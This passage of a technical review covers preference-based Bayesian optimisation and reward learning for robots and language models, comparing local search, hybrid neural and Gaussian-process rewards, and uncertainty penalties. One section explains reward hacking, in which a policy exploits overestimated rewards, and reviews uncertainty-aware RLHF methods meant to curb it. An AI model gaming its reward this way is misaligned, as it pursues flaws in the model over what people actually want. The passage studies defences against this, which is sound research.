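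Menn and colleagues respond by searching only near the best setting found so far. They developed three local methods for comparisons.

The trust-region method, TuRPBO, restricts the search to a box around the current best setting and uses Thompson sampling to pick a challenger inside it. If the challenger wins, it becomes the new centre. With d parameters, the box doubles in width after d wins in a row and halves after d losses in a row (or four, if d is smaller). Once the box becomes too small, the search restarts. With 102 parameters, the box therefore changes size at most once every 102 comparisons.

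The gradient method, GIPBO, estimates which direction is uphill. The slope of the GP's predicted reward has an exact formula, because the prediction is a sum of smooth bumps:

∇μ(x) = ∇k_*ᵀ K⁻¹ f̂

In GIPBO, a person answers d questions about settings near the current one, chosen to reduce the uncertainty in this slope. The algorithm then takes a step uphill and repeats the process. Choosing the questions takes a lot of computation because the uncertainty depends on the answer, so the algorithm has to refit the GP for both possible answers to every candidate question. GIPBOr, a version that needs less computation, picks the nearby settings at random.

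The third method, PrefSQP, also estimates the curvature of the reward, which indicates how far to go. Suppose a car is driving at 40 km/h and a person's reward is −(v − 50)². The slope at 40 is 20, which shows only that faster is better. The curvature is −2, and dividing the slope by its size gives a step of 10, which leads straight to 50. With many parameters, the same calculation uses a gradient vector g and a matrix of curvatures H:

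p = −H⁻¹ g

PrefSQP then uses Thompson sampling to choose a point between the current setting and the end of this step. The curvature estimate depends on the kernel's second derivatives, so it can be more sensitive than the gradient to errors in the Laplace approximation. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the curvature estimate helps.

People may also be unable to make the comparisons PrefSQP needs, because it compares the current setting only with settings at most 0.05 away, where every parameter runs from 0 to 1. For GIPBO, the researchers set 0.05 as the minimum distance because people may not notice smaller differences.

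### Local methods on functions with known rewards

Menn and colleagues compared these methods with several that search the whole space, including EUBO and GLISp. They ran each experiment ten times. A program answered all the comparisons, with errors corresponding to noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the reward's range.

The first experiments used reward functions drawn from a GP, with 8 to 96 inputs and a true lengthscale of 0.1 or 0.5. Each search began with two random points and tried 10d more, where d is the number of inputs. Local methods did best when there were many inputs and the lengthscale was short. PrefSQP was particularly good in these cases, while TuRPBO was the most reliable overall.

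The global methods remained competitive on smoother functions and with fewer inputs. On the smoothest functions, the local methods sometimes did worse than the global ones because they started near a poor peak and stayed there. TuRPBO was less prone to this because its first box is 0.8 wide in every direction. One global method, which uses the skew GP instead of the Laplace approximation, also did well with short lengthscales when given the correct kernel settings, but it was too slow to test with more than 32 inputs.

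On standard test functions with 6 to 64 inputs, the local methods again helped most on the larger and more irregular problems. PrefSQP consistently beat GIPBO, so the curvature estimate was useful despite the approximation error.

### Hopper and Walker2D

The robot tests gave the algorithms a better start because the researchers first tried 5d random controllers for each robot and began the search from the best of them. The search then ran for up to 10d further trials. This means 165 random trials and 330 search trials for Hopper, and 510 and 1,020 for Walker2D.

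The table gives each method's best return, with its standard deviation over ten runs, and the total return from all the controllers the method tried. A low total means that the robot performed badly for much of the search.

| Method | Hopper, best | Hopper, total | Walker2D, best | Walker2D, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuRPBO | 768 ± 305 | 91,796 | 275 ± 109 | 37,517 |
| GIPBOr | 453 ± 330 | 82,143 | 267 ± 131 | 40,389 |
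| PrefSQP | 427 ± 239 | 81,884 | 202 ± 83 | 31,895 |
| EUBO | 629 ± 301 | 7,324 | 122 ± 52 | −6,975 |
| GLISp | 630 ± 346 | 17,457 | 112 ± 47 | −5,921 |
| Evenly spread points | 360 ± 239 | 4,888 | 113 ± 39 | −6,580 |

On Walker2D, all three local methods found better controllers than the global ones. On Hopper, TuRPBO had the highest average, but its lead over EUBO and GLISp was less than half the standard deviation between runs, and the other two local methods did worse than EUBO and GLISp. The local methods' totals were far higher on both robots because they stayed near a controller that already worked, which could prevent many falls on a real robot.

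Much of this depends on the warm start. When the search began from two random controllers, the gradient and curvature methods found worse controllers than random search. TuRPBO performed better than those methods, but no better than random search on Hopper. These methods are therefore better suited to improving an existing controller than to finding one from scratch.

In the exoskeleton study, 30 trials took about an hour. At that rate, the 1,020 search trials for Walker2D would take a person 34 hours. Finding the best of the 510 warm-up controllers would require at least 509 more comparisons, because each comparison can eliminate only one controller. People could judge short video clips faster than gaits they have to walk with, but they would still have to answer far more questions than the 20 to 50 that people answered in the GP studies on real robots.

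The results also don't show how much of the benefit comes from searching locally. With measured scores, trust regions added nothing to a GP whose lengthscales grew with the number of inputs. Menn and colleagues didn't allow such long lengthscales, and a global search with them might have done better on Walker2D. Local search should keep its advantage if the true reward is rough, as in the experiments with a true lengthscale of 0.1.

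### Projections and other structural assumptions

Other methods reduce the number of dimensions by assuming that the reward has a simple structure. A projection method assumes that

f(x) = g(Ax)

where the matrix A turns the d inputs into a few combinations of them, and g is a reward over those combinations. If comfort depended only on walking speed and sideways sway, for example, the GP would need just two inputs, however many settings affect them. Some methods choose A at random and hope that it captures enough of the reward. Others select a few of the original inputs and ignore the rest. If the reward also depends on a direction that A leaves out, no number of answers will reveal it.

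Additive methods assume that the reward is a sum of functions, each with only a few inputs. They keep every input but leave out some interactions between inputs. For instance, a person may like long steps if they are slow and short steps if they are quick. Representing this preference requires a function of both step length and step duration, because a sum of separate functions of each can't capture it.

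Hvarfner and colleagues conclude that designers should make such assumptions when they have reason to believe them, not because a GP would otherwise fail. LineCoSpar makes a weaker assumption. It is most efficient when the reward has low-dimensional structure, but its lines can eventually point in any direction, so it can still move through the whole space when the reward has no such structure.

*Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2020) asks people to choose the best point along a line, for example with a slider, instead of comparing two points. A choice among 100 slider positions can provide up to 6.6 bits of information, while a choice between two points provides at most one. In the paper's simulations, slider questions worked much better than comparisons even when the algorithm chose both at random. The paper recommends slider questions whenever people can answer them, but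 says comparisons can be useful when they are more convenient and there are few dimensions. A slider works well for images or animations that update instantly, but it is less practical for an exoskeleton, because the wearer would have to walk with every setting they wanted to consider.

### Sparse Gaussian processes

Sparse GPs use inducing points to handle a large number of answers, but they do not address the difficulty of having many inputs. Every behaviour that matters must have an inducing point close enough to it, relative to the lengthscale. With ten inputs, a grid with points at just 0, 0.5 and 1 along each input has 3^10 = 59,049 points. Using a sparse GP with many inputs therefore requires assuming that the reward is very smooth or that only a small region is relevant.

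A cruder alternative for optimisation is to fit an ordinary GP to only the most recent observations. Doumont and colleagues did this with the latest 100 observations and the growing lengthscale prior, in searches with about 20,000 evaluations. The method was competitive with a sophisticated sparse GP and often reached similar results in far fewer iterations. It assumes that old observations are no longer needed to decide what to try next, which is reasonable once the search has moved to a better region.

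Few robots that learn from people need either method, because a person would tire of comparing options long before the comparisons filled the computer's memory.

### Good settings without a good reward function

Almost all of this evidence concerns reward optimisation. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) aimed to find the best option with few comparisons, and most later work on many parameters has had the same aim. A search can succeed while providing almost no information about rewards outside the region it covers. For example, a box that covers half the range of each of Hopper's 33 parameters contains about one part in 9 billion of the possible controllers. A GP fitted to comparisons inside that box may predict rewards well there, but elsewhere it returns to its prior.

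The methods that make the search practical also make the data less suitable for reward learning. Trust regions concentrate the questions around one setting, and fitting only recent observations discards earlier information about other regions. A reward model learned this way couldn't be relied on to rank unfamiliar behaviours if the robot's task changed.

The direct evidence on reward learning covers at most ten features, in the Swimmer task. When the true reward there was linear, the GP still performed worse than a linear model after 200 answers. The theoretical rates suggest that learning a reward over the whole feature space takes far more comparisons as features are added, unless the reward is very smooth. A designer who needs the whole reward function may therefore do better to reduce the number of inputs first, by choosing a few features by hand or learning them from other data.

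## Combining learned features with calibrated uncertainty

A GP reward needs a short list of well-chosen features, while a neural reward can learn from raw states or images but usually lacks a trustworthy posterior. Several groups have tried to get the benefits of both. Some use a network to turn each behaviour into a few numbers, then infer a posterior over simple reward functions of those numbers. Others keep the whole network and approximate a posterior over its weights.

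### Where the features can come from

Katz and colleagues (2021) learn extra features from the comparisons themselves and keep the designer's features alongside them. With one extra feature, the reward is

R(ξ) = w · Ψ(ξ) + w′ g_θ(ξ)

where g_θ is a neural network. If no designed feature measures jerky braking, g_θ can in principle pick it up from answers that the other features don't explain. But g_θ has far more weights than w, and the same answers have to determine both.

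Features can also be learned from trajectories that nobody has compared. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress each trajectory into a few numbers and reconstruct the trajectory from them. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained one on 1,000 trajectories of a JACO robot arm handing over objects. The autoencoder reduced each trajectory from 300 numbers (50 positions of six joints) to four.

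Four features are few enough for a Gaussian process. But an autoencoder keeps whatever helps to reconstruct the motion, which may not be what people care about. For example, a small turn of the wrist that points a cup's handle away from the person barely affects the reconstruction, so the four features may leave it out.

### A posterior on the last layer

The last hidden layer of a network trained on comparisons also provides features. Let h(ξ) be that layer's outputs, summed over the steps of trajectory ξ. The reward is then R(ξ) = w · h(ξ), which is linear in the learned features. A Bayesian last layer treats w as uncertain and the rest of the network as known. With a standard normal prior on w, R is a GP with kernel h(ξ) · h(ξ′). A squared-exponential kernel on h(ξ) would instead allow the reward to peak in the middle of the learned feature space.

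In both versions, the posterior leaves out any doubt about h. Under the linear version, the prior variance of the difference between two rewards is

‖h(ξ_A) − h(ξ_B)‖²

Suppose the network gives a gentle handover and a rough one the same h. The variance of their reward difference is then zero, so the model assigns them equal rewards with no uncertainty. The expected information gain from comparing them is also zero, so an algorithm that maximises information gain won't select the comparison that would expose the mistake. Retraining the network on answers to other comparisons may separate the two handovers, but the posterior doesn't indicate that retraining is needed.

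### Searching a learned behaviour space

Dennler and colleagues search learned feature spaces with a method called CMA-ES-IG. They assume the reward is linear in the features and keep a posterior over the weights. The person ranks three or four behaviours at a time instead of comparing two. The response model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best option and then the best of those left. A ranking of four behaviours carries up to 4.6 bits because there are 24 possible orders.

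Dennler and colleagues wanted to fix a drawback of choosing questions by information gain. The most informative options have equal estimated rewards. If the reward is linear, they differ only in directions perpendicular to the estimated weights. In their analysis, these options have rewards near zero once the estimate is nearly right, so the person keeps seeing mediocre behaviour and can't tell that the robot is learning.

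CMA-ES, an established search method, has the opposite problem. It draws options from a normal distribution over the feature space, moves the centre toward the ones the person ranks highly, and widens the distribution in directions that have led to improvement. The options get better, but they can look so alike that people struggle to rank them. CMA-ES-IG draws many options from the same distribution, groups them into clusters, and shows the person the centre of each cluster. It relies on the distance between the clusters to make the ranking informative, and doesn't calculate information gain.

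One hundred simulated people with linear rewards each gave 30 rankings of four options. The table shows how well the estimated weights matched the true ones, averaged over the session. A perfect match scores 1.

| Features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Information gain was the most accurate method with few features and the least accurate with many. With 32 features, it took 6.3 seconds to choose a question, compared with 5 milliseconds for CMA-ES-IG. The experiment doesn't show why its accuracy fell so far. The rule may be poor in large spaces, or the program may have failed to find the best question among so many.

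CMA-ES-IG showed people better options during the session in every simulation, including four tasks with four features each: landing a spacecraft, driving, and designing a robot's face and voice. Information gain learned the weights most accurately in all four tasks. Dennler and colleagues report that CMA-ES-IG was at most 0.03 worse, which they considered negligible, but their averages for the voice task differ by 0.05.

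Fourteen university students then taught the JACO arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught a tabletop robot called Blossom to express emotions through gestures. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated CMA-ES-IG 5.2 for adapting to them, compared with 4.7 for CMA-ES and 4.5 for information gain. They also preferred CMA-ES-IG overall. These ratings measure how the teaching felt, which favors a method that shows good options along the way. They don't show which method learned the students' preferences best.

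The linear reward is also a questionable choice for an autoencoder's features. Dennler and colleagues defend it by arguing that features can be arbitrarily complex, but training an autoencoder does nothing to make preferences linear in those features. If someone's favourite handover lies in the middle of the four-dimensional space, no linear reward can put its peak there. CMA-ES can still find that handover because it searches using only the rankings, not the estimated reward. A GP could represent the peak and can easily handle four to six features, but Dennler and colleagues didn't test one.

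### A posterior over the whole network

PreferenceEKF allows for uncertainty in every layer of the network. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, had to deal with the number of weights first. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units that scores Walker2D's 17 measurements has about 5,400 weights. A normal distribution over them needs a covariance matrix with 29 million entries. Zhou and Biyik therefore let the weights θ vary in only 200 directions:

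θ = θ* + A z

Here θ* is a fixed set of weights, A is a fixed matrix whose columns are the directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers. The covariance matrix of z has only 40,000 entries.

The directions come from a short warm-up, in which the algorithm trains the network on eight answered comparisons for 420 steps and keeps 200 snapshots of its weights. A singular value decomposition extracts the main directions in the snapshots, which become the columns of A. The last snapshot becomes θ*. The algorithm gives z a normal prior centred on zero.

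To choose a question, PreferenceEKF draws 100 values of z and turns each into a complete network. It uses the networks' predictions to estimate the information gain of each candidate question, as other algorithms do with sampled weights of a linear reward.

After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the mean μ and covariance Σ of z. Engineers use such filters to track moving objects from noisy sensor readings. Here z takes the place of the object's position, and the person's answer takes the place of the reading. Let p be the predicted probability that the person prefers A, and let y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The filter approximates p by a straight line in z, with slope

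H = p(1 − p) ∇(R_A − R_B)

and then updates

μ ← μ + K(y − p)

Σ ← Σ − KHΣ

where K = ΣHᵀ / (HΣHᵀ + V) and V is a noise variance that the designer sets. Directions with more uncertainty move further, and the answer reduces the uncertainty in the directions it bears on.

This is only an approximation to Bayes' rule under the Bradley-Terry model. The exact effect of an answer on z is proportional to its surprise, y − p. The filter multiplies this by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even question and 0.01 for one whose answer was 99% certain. Per unit of surprise, a wrong click on the nearly certain question has about 1/25 as much influence as an answer to the even one. This limits the damage from mistaken clicks, but also slows correction when the model is confidently wrong.

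The filter uses each answer only once, whereas competing methods retrain on every answer so far. This makes the filter faster, but it also has more settings to tune. Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to the prior variance, to V, and to the small amount of noise that the filter adds to z before each update. With a large prior variance and a small V, predictions improved for the first few answers and then got steadily worse. When a robot starts learning from a new person, there are few answers to spare for tuning these settings.

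### What PreferenceEKF gained

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded robot trajectories. The tasks include running and hopping, twirling a pen with a robot hand, and navigating mazes. A program answered 60 comparisons between clips of 50 steps and got roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong. They ran each method 12 times per task.

The first of the four baselines was an ensemble of five networks. The second, dropout, varies its predictions by switching off random parts of one network. The third, Laplace, fits a normal distribution around the trained weights of the whole network. The fourth, the last-layer baseline, samples from the posterior of the final layer's weights.

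The score is the average log-likelihood of new answers, measured throughout the session and rescaled. The table shows how much each method gained by choosing questions instead of asking random ones, and how far PreferenceEKF led each baseline when both chose their questions.

| Method | Gain from choosing questions | PreferenceEKF's lead |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (not significant) | – |
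| Ensemble | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.25 |
| Laplace, whole network | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Last layer | 0.03 | 0.01 (not significant) |

PreferenceEKF predicted answers almost as well with random questions as with those it selected, so its good predictions did not come from choosing better questions. Even with random questions, it was about 0.04 ahead of an ensemble that selected its own. Two other common rules for choosing questions did not beat random choice for PreferenceEKF or the last-layer method. PreferenceEKF already had part of its lead before the first question. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the baselines overfit the eight warm-up comparisons, while PreferenceEKF used them mainly to find directions.

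The last-layer result is the most useful for choosing between hybrids. A posterior over only the 64 weights in the networks' final layer did about as well as one that extended to every layer. But the last-layer method took 780 minutes to run, compared with 12 for PreferenceEKF. Much of that gap comes from the sampler, which took more than 500 steps after every answer. A Laplace approximation for 64 weights would be much faster, but the study tested Laplace only on the whole network.

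PreferenceEKF's probabilities were also fairly reliable. A model is calibrated if, for example, people choose the options it gives an 80% probability 80% of the time. On the one task where Zhou and Biyik reported calibration in detail, PreferenceEKF had the lowest average calibration error. The ensemble did slightly better on the Brier score, which also rewards sharp predictions.

The researchers also tested PreferenceEKF on images, using three tasks from V-D4RL, a version of the same benchmark with camera views. An image network pretrained on ordinary photographs turned each view into 512 numbers. They fine-tuned this network on 150 answered comparisons, froze it, and ran the filter on a small reward network on top. They compared PreferenceEKF only with an ensemble and dropout, because the other two baselines needed too much computation. It matched the ensemble and beat dropout. Choosing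 which comparisons to ask about helped on only some of the tasks.

Zhou and Biyik also tested the methods on existing labels from crowd workers for the D4RL tasks. None of the methods fitted these labels well, and choosing which questions to ask didn't help any of them. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to the workers wanting different things, which a single reward can't represent. The workers may also have judged the clips by something other than the sum of rewards, as in the experiments on regret. These labels aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the evidence that PreferenceEKF learns well from one person's answers comes entirely from simulated people.

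Better predictions didn't lead to better robot policies either. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods gave similar results, equal to or slightly worse than training on the true reward.

The experiments with PreferenceEKF included no GP baseline, even where one would have been practical. One test used recordings of real robot arms, described by seven numbers per step, with a successful attempt always preferred to a failed one. PreferenceEKF and the last-layer method did best on this test. A GP that sums its kernel over the steps could have used the same seven numbers, and fitting it to 68 comparisons would have been quick.

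### Why optimisation finds the errors

A reward model can predict most answers correctly and still lead a robot to behave badly, because the robot searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. That behaviour may be good, or the model may have overestimated its reward. The more behaviours the robot considers, the more likely it is to find a large overestimate. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the policy exploits a particular flaw.

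Suppose a robot knows one familiar behaviour whose true reward is 2, and the model estimates that reward as 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The robot can also choose among 100 unfamiliar behaviours. Their true rewards are all 0, but each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those 100 estimates will be about 2.5 on average, so a robot that picks the behaviour with the highest estimate will usually choose an unfamiliar one and get a reward of 0.

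Subtracting one standard deviation from every estimate solves the problem. The familiar behaviour scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the unfamiliar one with the highest estimate scores 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. But this works only if the model's standard deviations reflect how unreliable its estimates are. If the standard deviation for the unfamiliar behaviours is 0.3 instead, the overestimated behaviour scores 2.2 and ranks first again.

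A correct posterior helps even without a penalty, because its mean pulls unreliable estimates toward the prior. If the prior and the response model are both right, the behaviour with the highest posterior mean isn't overestimated on average. The penalty protects against bad choices when they are somewhat wrong, or when the harm from a bad outcome would exceed the benefit from a good one. ROIAL's rule for avoiding unpleasant exoskeleton gaits is a penalty of this kind, applied to a GP.

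### Uncertain rewards for language models

The most direct recent tests of such penalties come from work on language models, where developers train a reward model on preferences between written responses and then optimise the language model against it. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with identical settings, but the models gave the same response widely different scores.

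They then penalised uncertainty during policy training. The usual method maximises the estimated reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_0, the language model before this training. Banerjee and colleagues multiply the penalty by the variance of the estimate, so the policy maximises the average of

R̂(y) − σ²(y) ln( π(y)/π_0(y) )

where y is a response. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best policy:

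ln( π(y)/π_0(y) ) = (R̂(y) − ν)/σ²(y) − 1

The number ν makes the probabilities add up to 1. If σ² is very large, the fraction is close to 0, and the response keeps about 37% of its original probability however high its estimated reward is. Comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, but this constant doesn't affect the probabilities because adding it to every reward raises ν by the same amount. The simpler formula in the paper omits ν, so its probabilities do depend on the constant.

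In a toy problem with three options, the worst option had the least certain reward. Policies that ignored the variance did worse than choosing at random in 39% of 1,000 simulations, compared with 0.15% for policies that used it.

The gain was smaller but still clear for GPT-2, a small language model, with uncertainty estimated from the ten reward models. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with each method and scored them with a larger reward model. The penalty cut the share that did worse than the reference policy from 29% to 5% but hardly changed the average reward. In six other experiments, the share fell from 18–48% to 6–41%. These results are weaker evidence about reward models because Banerjee and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by asking a language model for a range of plausible scores.

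Conformal prediction checks uncertainty against held-out data instead of deriving it from a posterior. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each response. They then set the width of the ranges so that about 90% of the scores in a separate calibration set fell inside. During policy training, a response's influence is multiplied by

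signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

where the noise variance comes from the width of its range. With a signal variance of 4, a response with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its influence, and one with a noise variance of 36 keeps 10%.

The ranges helped identify reliable predictions. On the half of the test responses with the narrowest ranges, the model explained 54% to 98% of the variation in scores across three data sets. An ordinary reward model explained 36% to 85% on randomly chosen halves. However, Pan and colleagues report no results from training a policy, so their claim that the method reduces reward hacking remains untested.

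Using this method on a robot raises two problems. First, calibration needs numerical scores, and comparisons don't provide a reward value to check against a range. A designer could calibrate the predicted answers instead, but this would give less information about the size of the rewards. Second, the guarantee covers only behaviours like those in the calibration set, while optimisation pushes the policy toward different ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts of this kind may make the ranges unreliable.

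### Fixed embeddings as a test of the representation

Language models also make it possible to study, with little computation, how much worse a reward model performs when its representation is fixed. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model produces as it processes a text. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on embeddings of 2,048 numbers without changing the language model. On 10,000 samples, a small network trained in 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning a language model with two billion weights as the reward model took 79 minutes on a graphics processor.

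Sun and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 500 to 10,000 and the share labelled wrongly from 5% to 45%. With few comparisons or many errors, the models on fixed embeddings did as well as the fine-tuned one or better. On the helpfulness data, the fine-tuned model did better than the others as the comparisons became more numerous and accurate. As one would expect, a fixed representation lets a model learn from fewer comparisons but limits what it can learn when they are plentiful. Robots that learn from one person nearly always have few comparisons, which favours fixed features, provided someone has already learned good ones.

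One could use the same set-up to compare a GP with a network on identical features. Sun and colleagues used a small network and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Neither provides a posterior in its standard form. A GP could easily handle 500 comparisons, but with 2,048 inputs it would need either a very long lengthscale or a further reduction to a few features.

### What hybrids still assume

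With a hybrid, the designer doesn't have to design every feature by hand but still has to choose between a parametric and a non-parametric reward. For example, once an autoencoder has reduced a handover to four numbers, the reward can be linear in those numbers or a GP over them. PreferenceEKF is parametric because it always has 200 adjustable numbers after the warm-up. It can't represent a preference that requires changing the weights in directions those numbers don't cover.

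These methods also need data from sources other than the person. Dennler and colleagues collected 1,000 to 1,500 trajectories for each robot, and they list their reliance on such collections as a limitation because varied and successful behaviours are hard to gather. PreferenceEKF worked with only eight comparisons, or even none, when the inputs were already compact measurements. For images, it needed a network trained on photographs and 150 comparisons before it could begin.

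The more serious assumption is that the representation retains what the person cares about. If the features don't encode whether a cup is tilted, a penalty for uncertainty gives no protection, because the robot can tilt the cup without entering a region where the model's uncertainty is high.
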